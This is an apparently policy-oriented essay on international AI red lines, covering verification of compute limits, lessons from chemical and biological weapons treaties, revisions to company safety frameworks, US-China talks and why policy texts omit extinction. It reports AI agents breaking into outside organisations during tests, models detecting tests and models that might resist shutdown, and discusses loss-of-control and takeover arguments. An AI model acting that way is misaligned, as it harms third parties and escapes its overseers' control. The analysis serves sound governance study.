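No one has tested most of this equipment against a determined cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the methods based on chips and sensors until research advances substantially. The methods based on people are available now but less certain. Each of the six methods might be enough on its own if fully developed, and combining them would guard against the failure of any one.

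Even with perfect monitoring of clusters, inspectors could confirm that a training run stayed under a certain size without learning whether the model was safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the size of training runs as a stand-in for danger because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for inspectors to verify a proper safety case. This method misses small models, including the specialised biological ones mentioned earlier. It would also miss the copy on the rented server, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

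### What two weapons treaties can teach

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped to found the treaty and then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments that doubted this had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally acknowledged the truth in 1992.

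The more ambitious Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 requires members to declare their stockpiles and relevant factories. Inspectors from the OPCW, a permanent organisation in The Hague, visit them. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the OPCW has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That total excludes any weapons members did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the weapons it had declared, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspection produced an official finding that Syria's allies could not easily dismiss, although it did not stop the cheating.

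These cases are good evidence that a red line on a dangerous technology needs inspectors, but weaker evidence about how inspection of AI would work. A tonne of nerve agent is gone once it has been burned, but if a company deletes a model's weights in front of an inspector, another copy may survive elsewhere. Inspectors therefore couldn't track progress by watching a stockpile shrink. Destroying the declared chemical weapons also took until 2023, while a frontier model can go from the best in the world to out of date in a few months.

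AI has more in common with biology. The equipment that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens, so an inspector who finds a fermenter learns little about what its owner intends. Companies also worried that inspections would expose trade secrets, which is partly why the United States in 2001 rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Software is easier to check than a laboratory in one respect, because inspectors can run a model thousands of times to see what it does, though some models can detect a test. A cluster of 100,000 chips is also much harder to hide than a fermenter.

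### Three pillars, and several legal routes

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* ask that any future treaty include a clear list of prohibitions, robust verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body, set up by the member states, to oversee implementation. The Biological Weapons Convention has only the list of prohibitions, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has all three.

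Under the organisers' plan, national governments would do most of the daily work by licensing advanced systems, ordering safety audits and punishing violations. An international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would write common audit procedures and check compliance independently. The organisers think the International Network of AI Safety and Security Institutes could help. Its members know how to test models, but they have no right to enter a company without its consent, so governments would have to give them new powers. The plan also does not specify who would decide disputes over whether a red line had been crossed. Past disputes over self-replication suggest such cases would come up early.

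Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the warnings from technology companies' own leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A new treaty is the most obvious option, but lawyers have other tools, including rules that already apply. An earlier article in Just Security notes that the principle of non-intervention forbids states to use AI to influence another country's elections or attack its critical sectors, but that international law has few means of enforcement. These rules also mostly govern what states do to each other, so they hardly apply to a company that trains a dangerous model at home.

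Experts can spell out what existing law requires when governments cannot agree. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Harold Koh helped form the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers who published statements on how the law applies to cyber operations against hospitals, elections and infrastructure. More than 100 specialists signed each statement. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, Koh said that official groups working on such norms had all reached a stalemate, and that the Oxford Process planned to take up AI too. Its statements are not binding, but a court or foreign ministry can cite them. A statement on AI might say what a government must do once it learns that an AI agent on its territory is attacking computers abroad.

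Another possible response to a breach is liability for the damage it causes. The legal scholar Silja Vöneky, interviewed in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, distinguishes this from fines, which give companies a reason to follow the rules, and considers liability neglected. If a model causes deaths in several countries, it is unclear whether the company, its home state or both would have to pay. Clear liability rules would make companies more careful in advance. But people can claim damages only if they have suffered damage, so liability suits bans on uses and behaviours better than bans on capabilities.

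Countries without frontier developers could also act through trade. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports a suggestion by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members require tests before deployment and independent audits for access to their combined markets. These countries would not need permission from Washington or Beijing. The threat of losing access would work on companies that want to sell there, though a company might respond by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use, which the trade rules would not cover.

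### Would rivals let inspectors in?

The main objection to all this is that the United States and China will not open their leading laboratories to each other. Browne (2026), in *China’s maritime playbook for AI*, sees no prospect of anything like an arms control agreement on powerful models, because China would regard it as a form of containment. *Treaty-Following AI* lists intrusive monitoring of states' activities among the hurdles to agreements on advanced AI. Another reason for the reluctance is practical, since an inspector with access to a model's weights could copy the whole product onto a few disks, whereas one who tours a missile factory cannot take a missile away. Trager also sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now and instead proposes an international organisation to set standards, modelled partly on the boards that set them for global finance.

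In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But a government that wants mutual restraint can still fear being the only one to practise it. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that development and deployment can be constrained in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

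Verification may not require opening the laboratories, either. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant and checked what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Neither side had free access to the other's factory. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would do something similar for a data centre. The devices, vetted beforehand by both governments, would report whether the chips had done the declared work without revealing the model or the code. Vöneky cites the Antarctic Treaty, whose members accept unannounced inspections of their research stations. This example is less encouraging than it sounds, because polar stations have few secrets to protect.

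China would also want something in return. In an article summarised in Dog Shirt Daily's *Yeah, No*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose that the United States give up its restrictions on chip exports in exchange for a mutual slowdown. They accept that Chinese systems could then catch up with or even overtake American ones, and think a deal probably requires parity. Many people in Washington would find that unacceptable. They may prefer an alternative mentioned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, in which the United States protects its lead with strong export controls and very strong security, and so may not need an agreement. But a lead over China would not stop an American company from losing control of its own model.

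For now, the objection holds. At their summit on 24 September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. The law professor Lee Jae-min, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, calls it the one noteworthy result of a largely ceremonial meeting. A hotline lets one government ask the other what is happening, but gives it no way to check the answer. The situation could change quickly after a disaster or a near miss. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 each led to deep and fairly rapid cooperation, even between rivals. Political will can appear within weeks of such a shock, but tamper-proof sensors that both sides trust would take far longer to build, which is the argument for funding their development now.

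## Whether red lines have held so far

Most red lines on AI are less than three years old, so their record is short. To compare them, it helps to ask whether the line was clear, whether anyone detected a crossing, whether the promised response came, and whether behaviour changed. An older case from outside AI shows why each question needs its own answer.

### Syria in 2013

In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line and "change my calculus". A year later, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. UN inspectors confirmed within weeks that sarin had been used. Obama prepared air strikes, then decided to ask Congress for approval first. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the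 Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

Critics say the red line failed because Syria crossed it, the United States never carried out the air strikes, and other governments learned that they could discount American threats. Defenders of the decision, including Obama, reply that the threat of force removed a stockpile that bombing could not have destroyed safely. Both readings fit the facts because Obama had never said what the response would be. He broke his word if he had promised to punish an attack, but largely kept it if he had promised to get rid of the weapons.

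Syria's behaviour changed less than the tonnage suggests. Chlorine attacks continued from 2014, and a sarin attack in 2017 killed dozens more people. The United States responded with missiles, but Syrian forces used chlorine in the town of Douma a year later. So the punishment that critics wanted in 2013 might not have stopped the attacks either.

### Company thresholds since Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Seoul text set no thresholds of its own, so how clear the commitment is depends on what each company wrote afterwards.

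Anthropic keeps a detailed public log of its changes. The log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records eight revisions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Revision | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate autonomously leads to more testing, and no longer to stronger safeguards automatically | Looser |
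| October 2024 | Models that can significantly advance AI research get a threshold of their own | Tighter |
| March 2025 | Helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes becomes a threshold | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | The pledge to pause disappears, and Anthropic starts to publish regular risk reports, some with outside review | Looser on halting, tighter on disclosure |
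| April 2026 | The research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Reinterpreted |
| July 2026 | Anthropic does not count the research threshold as met if AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes | Reinterpreted |

Many people regard self-replication as the standard example of a red line, but Anthropic stopped treating it as a firm trigger after a year. The company had adopted the trigger provisionally and came to think that replication at the level it had chosen did not warrant stronger safeguards.

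The same revision doubled the longest interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) admits that it had just finished one round three days late and had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and argued that the shorter interval had forced its teams to rush. Fewer, better tests may well be an improvement, but they need a larger safety margin because abilities can grow more between them. If ability doubles every four months, it grows a further 68% in three extra months.

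In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a requirement of its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward. Anthropic did, however, put the promised stronger safeguards in place as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them.

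OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also tightened some parts of their frameworks and loosened others. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it said so publicly and kept its own protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it extended its framework to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist being shut down.

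### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy went further than most by requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped this requirement on 24 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult".

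The company says its reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. A board member quoted by Semafor defended the more flexible policy as an alternative to binding the company in advance. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

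Two conditional promises to delay remain:

- If Anthropic has a model over the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

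Neither of Anthropic's promises is likely to apply often. Dario Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the clear lead that the first promise depends on is unusual. The second promise no longer binds Anthropic if even one competitor is careless.

Observers disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in such promises from any developer. In *The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced and explained each change, but the rest of the charge is correct about the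 promise to pause. Anthropic withdrew that promise for cases where competitors don't stop, which is when it would be most valuable.

The thresholds also moved as models came closer to them. Before April 2026, a reader could have taken the research threshold to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. On that reading, the staff polls mentioned earlier suggest that Anthropic crossed the line well before November. The company says it always meant a doubling of the pace of progress, which is a much higher bar. In its example, if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind its models by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. The July revision made little difference in practice, because METR found that the overall pace had roughly doubled.

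Detection was slow. The acceleration that METR measured began around October 2025, but Anthropic did not announce that it had met the threshold until 13 months later. Some delay is unavoidable because nobody can measure a year's progress in a month, but the models kept doing research during those 13 months.

The response so far mixes planned and improvised steps. Anthropic had promised ambitious security projects, which it launched by April. It had also promised internal testing that would find more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the testing goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The policy also calls for comprehensive logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

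On 30 November Amodei announced more than the policy required. Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was moving more than 100 more employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

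The sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know the delay happened. Only the company knew the original date, and only it will decide when its safety work is good enough. Its stock market filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a filing carries legal risk. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model for four months earlier in the year, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). The company can evidently restrain itself without a binding rule, but outsiders cannot rely on it to do so again.

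WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that, in the same essay, Amodei called for a law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would resemble the rule his company had dropped nine months earlier, but would also apply to competitors.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

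On the day Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until the end of that week to relax its rules against domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic refused, though it risked losing the $200 million contract described above.

President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. Brookings notes that in June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The legal dispute was still going on in mid-November, according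 to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

This is the clearest case of a company keeping to a red line despite real harm to itself. The line was easier to keep than a capability threshold because nobody had to measure anything, the customer asked openly for the change, and management settled the matter with a single decision. If the Pentagon had run the model on its own secure networks and used it for surveillance without asking, Anthropic might never have found out.

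Anthropic's refusal limited what the company would supply but had much less effect on what the government may do. An agency that wants to analyse the communications of millions of citizens can look for another supplier, and the June memorandum gives every supplier a financial reason to agree. A law against such surveillance would apply whichever model the agency used.

### Agreements between states

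In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The principle clearly rules out an AI system launching a missile on its own, but it is much less clear whether it allows software to detect an apparent attack, rank the possible responses and give an officer four minutes to approve one. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems, and the two leaders did not agree on how to respond to a violation. Nobody has reported a violation, possibly because nobody could detect one. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

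The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes how, in September 2026, two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts suggested ways to extend the principle. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

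These proposals address the danger of mistaken retaliation. An AI system that malfunctions or exceeds its instructions might break into a nuclear network, and the country under attack would have minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered it. A ban would not prevent the malfunction, but it would give the government whose system had gone wrong a reason to admit it quickly, since both sides would already have agreed not to order such attacks.

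Neither government publicly endorsed the proposals. When Trump and Xi met on 24 September, they agreed on the hotline mentioned earlier but on no new red lines. Even the hotline may be of little use, because an exchange of automated cyberattacks could be over before Chinese officials answer. They did not answer calls on the existing military line during the February 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that officials in Beijing will not talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

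Rules on autonomous weapons have taken much longer. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

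There is therefore still no agreed red line. Meanwhile, military use of AI has advanced. In September, China's minister of state security cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran as evidence that AI now has a key role on the battlefield. Any rule that emerges in 2028 will have to restrict weapons that armies already own and have used, which is harder than banning weapons nobody has built.

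### The break-ins of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, the attack described above. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations, which the company declined to name. Anthropic had found the cases in a review of 141,000 evaluation runs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists further disclosures. One on 5 August concerned a break-in by Meta's Muse after what Meta called a misconfiguration during a security test. On 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about the attacks, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May.

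It is hard to say whether these systems crossed a red line. The Beijing statement's limit covers only cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The Global Call's example concerns critical infrastructure, which probably doesn't include a repository of AI models. OpenAI's promise to halt development depends on a measured level of ability, so a break-in does not automatically trigger it. None of these texts explicitly forbids an AI agent from leaving a test and attacking a stranger's computers, though most people would say an agent should never do that.

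Detection depended on chance and on the companies' own efforts. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, about a week before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had to search its old records, and the public learned of Google's incidents four months after they happened. No authority was responsible for collecting and comparing reports from all four companies.

Since nobody had agreed on a response beforehand, each company chose its own. METR began an investigation into the incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in September Amodei called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The White House accord followed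 a day later. Some behaviour changed about two months after the first disclosure, but no rule determined how long any company should hold back or what it had to fix first.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure that these were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its organisers' more detailed plan was less ambitious. By the same date, either the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch talks on a binding treaty. The plan also included several steps along the way:

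| Step in the organisers' plan | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Countries in the G7's Hiroshima process on AI promote red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS | G7 leaders adopted nine declarations in June, including one on protecting minors online, but their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process |
| States endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit | The summit declaration contained none |
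| The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes a brief on verifiable red lines | The panel published its first report in July, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies |
| The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva defines a set of red lines | All 193 member states met in July, and some experts found the discussion abstract |
| A resolution or ministerial statement opens negotiations | Heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September |

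No operational agreement with enforcement exists, and none will appear in the last weeks of the year. The Global Dialogue meets again in May 2027 and has no mandate beyond that session. The scientific panel's silence is significant because its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, both signed the Global Call. They argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

Governments' priorities help explain the slow pace. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser who stressed adoption and economic growth. An executive order Trump had signed in June offers developers a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to their models, and expressly rules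 out mandatory licensing.

Supporters of the campaign can still point to some progress, since few heads of state would have signed a joint appeal on frontier models a year earlier. But the September appeal is a declaration, so a developer can ignore it without breaking any law.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Was the line clear? | Who detected a crossing? | Did the promised response come? | Did behaviour change? |
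|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's chemical weapons | Mostly | Intelligence services and UN inspectors | Obama had not specified one | Partly, for a time |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Only after two revisions | Anthropic, five days after METR published its findings | In part | Yes, beyond what the policy required |
| Anthropic's military limits | Yes | Nobody had to, since the Pentagon asked openly | Yes, Anthropic refused | Anthropic kept its limits, and the government turned to others |
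| US-China nuclear principle | Only in extreme cases | Nobody is able to check | The leaders had not specified one | Unknown |
| Break-ins by AI agents | No | A victim, the companies and a newspaper | Nobody had agreed on one | Somewhat |

The responses column is the weakest. Only Anthropic had said in advance what it would do, and in both of its cases it did at least part of what it had said. Elsewhere people improvised after the event, and the outcome depended on who was in office, what competitors were doing and how much attention the press paid. A response written down beforehand may not be carried out, as the abandoned pledge to pause shows, but it makes a retreat visible. Critics could hold Anthropic to account because it had published its promise.

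The organizations that set red lines could usually also change them. Companies rewrote their thresholds as their models got close to those thresholds, often for defensible reasons and without needing outside permission. The military limits survived because Anthropic did not want to change them. None of these cases involved an independent authority with the power to stop a company from crossing a line, so they don't show what would happen if a company wanted to cross a line that such an authority could enforce.

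The record probably also understates how well red lines have worked, because successes are harder to see than failures. If the nuclear principle has discouraged a general in either country from automating a launch decision, the public is unlikely to hear of it, whereas a break-in at Hugging Face makes headlines around the world.

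## Why policy texts leave extinction out

People who draft policy texts rarely explain what they chose to leave out. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is an exception, because one of its organisers publicly discussed its omission of extinction.

### A deliberate omission

The four-paragraph call warns that AI may soon be far more capable than people, and that this would worsen dangers including man-made pandemics, mass unemployment, security threats, human rights abuses, and disinformation and manipulation, some of it aimed at children. It also says that many experts expect meaningful human control to become increasingly difficult in the coming years. It does not mention extinction or existential risk.

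Some signatories went further in their own statements. In the launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), Stuart Russell said that highly capable AI could be the most significant event in human history and that world powers must make sure "it is not the last".

When the organisers announced the call on an online forum, one reader supported it but was disappointed that it left out extinction. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of CeSIA and one of the campaign's two lead organisers, replied that the team had hesitated a lot before deciding not to centre the message on extinction. He said the campaign wanted the broadest and most influential coalition it could get, and the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. He also argued that losing meaningful human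 control is the precursor to most worst-case scenarios, including extinction. Feedback from early signatories suggested that policymakers and the public would find loss of control more concrete.

Another reader asked whether "prevented" meant something specific or just that the word would have put people off. In the explanation, Segerie names nobody who refused to sign because of the word. The explanation deserves some weight because it is the judgement of people who did the recruiting, but outsiders cannot check it.

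Other readers took the organisers' side. One thought extinction too vague for such a text. Another preferred to warn of "disempowerment", arguing that extinction is a more speculative later step that people may dismiss as science fiction. A third worried that the campaign's examples did not mention superintelligence, which might reinforce the impression that serious people don't discuss it. Segerie answered that the example on self-improvement covers a precursor to superintelligence.

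The organisers also kept specific red lines out of the call. Segerie said that including one would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project", and that even the core team was unsure how to word them. When a critic accused the campaign of "tactical conflations", Segerie asked for examples and said that the FAQ made clear what people were signing. That reply is only partly convincing, because the FAQ appears under a note that its answers may not reflect every signatory's views.

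### Signatures and concreteness

Of their reasons for leaving extinction out, organisers are most likely to admit to wanting more signatures, but the evidence that mentioning extinction drives signatories away is mixed. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how the campaign group ControlAI ignored advice to speak of "downside risks" and concentrate on current issues. In just over a year, the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 have backed its campaign, which names extinction and superintelligence.

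Lawmakers are an easier audience than governments, though. A member of parliament who signs a campaign statement speaks only for themselves, and those who agree to a briefing may already be curious. A serving prime minister has to consider allies, ministries and the next trade negotiation. The heads of state who signed the Global Call had all left office, so they were freer than serving leaders to use strong language, but the organisers also wanted a text that governments could take up later.

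Cautious wording does not guarantee signatures either. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 had more signatories than the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration, which had 29, or the Seoul leaders' declaration, which had 11, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. But the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it, even though it did not mention extinction. The British government wanted more clarity on global governance and more on national security. The American government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

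Both countries and China had signed the Bletchley declaration, even though it warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". So governments will sometimes sign a text that contains an alarming word. "Catastrophic" is easier to accept than "extinction" partly because it can mean many things.

A better reason to name loss of control instead of extinction is that regulators can check for it and count incidents, which would be useful even if everybody agreed about the danger. An official can ask a developer whether it can switch off its model, whether any agent has left a test environment and how long it took anyone to notice. Comparable questions about extinction can't be answered until it is too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* introduces a framework for monitoring the risk of losing control, so that policymakers learn of warning signs while they can still act on them.

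### Probability, remit and reputation

Drafters can agree to forbid an act without agreeing on how likely it is to kill everyone, but they may have to agree on that likelihood if the rule mentions extinction. One of the stricter red lines Segerie later suggested would ban the release of any AI system with "a non-trivial probability of killing everyone". A panel of experts chosen by an international institution would determine the probability. Segerie compares this with nuclear power and aviation, where he says the accepted limit is one catastrophe in 10,000 years. That number is arbitrary, but having a number makes people act when they exceed it.

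One weakness of the comparison is that engineers can estimate how often a valve or an engine fails because many have failed before, but there is no record of past extinctions caused by AI. Suppose five experts on a panel put the probability of extinction from AI at 10% and the other five put it at 0.01%. The ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for combining such estimates, is about 0.3%. The method of averaging alone changes the answer by a factor of 16, and so would replacing a few of the experts.

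One supporter of the Global Call reported from conversations with people in regulation that those who knew a little about existential risk often became more sceptical when they found that experts disagreed about probabilities, timelines and definitions. A drafter who expects this reaction has a reason to leave extinction out, however likely they personally think it is.

The drafting body's legal remit also affects what a text covers. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise rules for its single market, and member states keep responsibility for national security. The Council of Europe works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its AI convention focuses on these areas. People in such institutions tend to start with the harms their existing law covers, such as discrimination or unsafe products.

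But a narrow remit seldom forces a body to ignore larger dangers. The preamble to the AI Act mentions models that copy themselves, and human extinction would violate the right to life. Remit is probably a better explanation for why a text puts certain harms first than for why it leaves extinction out.

Fear of seeming unserious can keep people who believe in extinction risk from raising it. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that delegates at the February 2025 summit heard from the opening address onward that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Presentations on emerging security threats took place in hotels around the city. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that the programme also included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris.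 If a diplomat had proposed a paragraph on extinction there, other delegates might have stopped listening to anything else the diplomat said.

The Global Call came out seven months after that summit, and its organisers would have had good reason to expect the same response. The stigma has since weakened in some places. The essay *The current bottleneck is political will*, from July 2026, counts 40 current members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), up from a handful in early 2023. It also estimates that at least a third of the policymakers encountered at international forums are below the lowest level on its scale of engagement with the subject. So some drafters may leave extinction out simply because they have never considered it.

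### The case for disbelief

Someone who does not believe that AI could cause extinction has no reason to mention it. People who hold this view have several arguments, not all of which depend on AI remaining weak.

One argument for leaving extinction out is that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. People live on remote islands, in research stations and aboard submarines, and even a terrible war or pandemic would probably leave survivors. An AI system would also need people to run power stations and make chips until machines could do that work. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that it would be immensely challenging for AI to cause extinction in any of these ways, but they could not rule it out.

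A second argument is that intelligence alone does not give a system power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a system able to plan a takeover still needs access to money, machines and institutions, and that people decide how much access to grant. Banks, hospitals and armies adopt new technology slowly and can build in checks as they go. Yann LeCun, another winner of the Turing Award, has argued for years that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate.

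Disbelievers also object to how fear of extinction affects policy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that attempts to stop the spread of powerful AI could concentrate it in a few hands and leave everyone else less able to cope with accidents. Others say that focusing on a speculative disaster draws attention away from people AI already harms, and that leaving extinction out corrects this imbalance. A commentary published by eTrade for all, a partnership led by the UN's trade and development agency, describes the 2025 Paris statement as an end to the predominant focus on long-term risks. The statement dealt more with jobs, consumer protection and market concentration.

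The argument about power looks weaker after the break-ins of July 2026, in which AI agents obtained access that nobody had granted them. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post from that September, describes how the attack on Hugging Face changed the mind of someone who had read about extinction for years but remained fairly sceptical that it could happen soon. This is one person's reaction, and the writer was already close to the people who worry most. The argument about physical difficulty is largely unaffected, because breaking into a software repository is far easier than killing eight billion people.

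### Telling tactics from disbelief

Readers can infer something about drafters' concerns from the acts a policy text restricts. A ban on synthetic child abuse images is little help, because everybody has a reason to support one. A limit on AI self-improvement makes much more sense to someone who thinks that AI systems might escape human control, as does a rule that people must be able to shut a system down even if it resists. Rules that cover training and internal use are another clue, since a drafter who worries only about harm to customers could regulate AI systems only once companies sell them.

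The Global Call's examples include bans on unauthorised self-improvement and on systems that people cannot immediately terminate. These examples, together with Segerie's explanation and the stricter lines he suggested, are strong evidence that the organisers left extinction out for tactical reasons. They are weaker evidence about the signatories' motives, since a former minister, for example, could have signed out of concern for children or elections without reading the examples.

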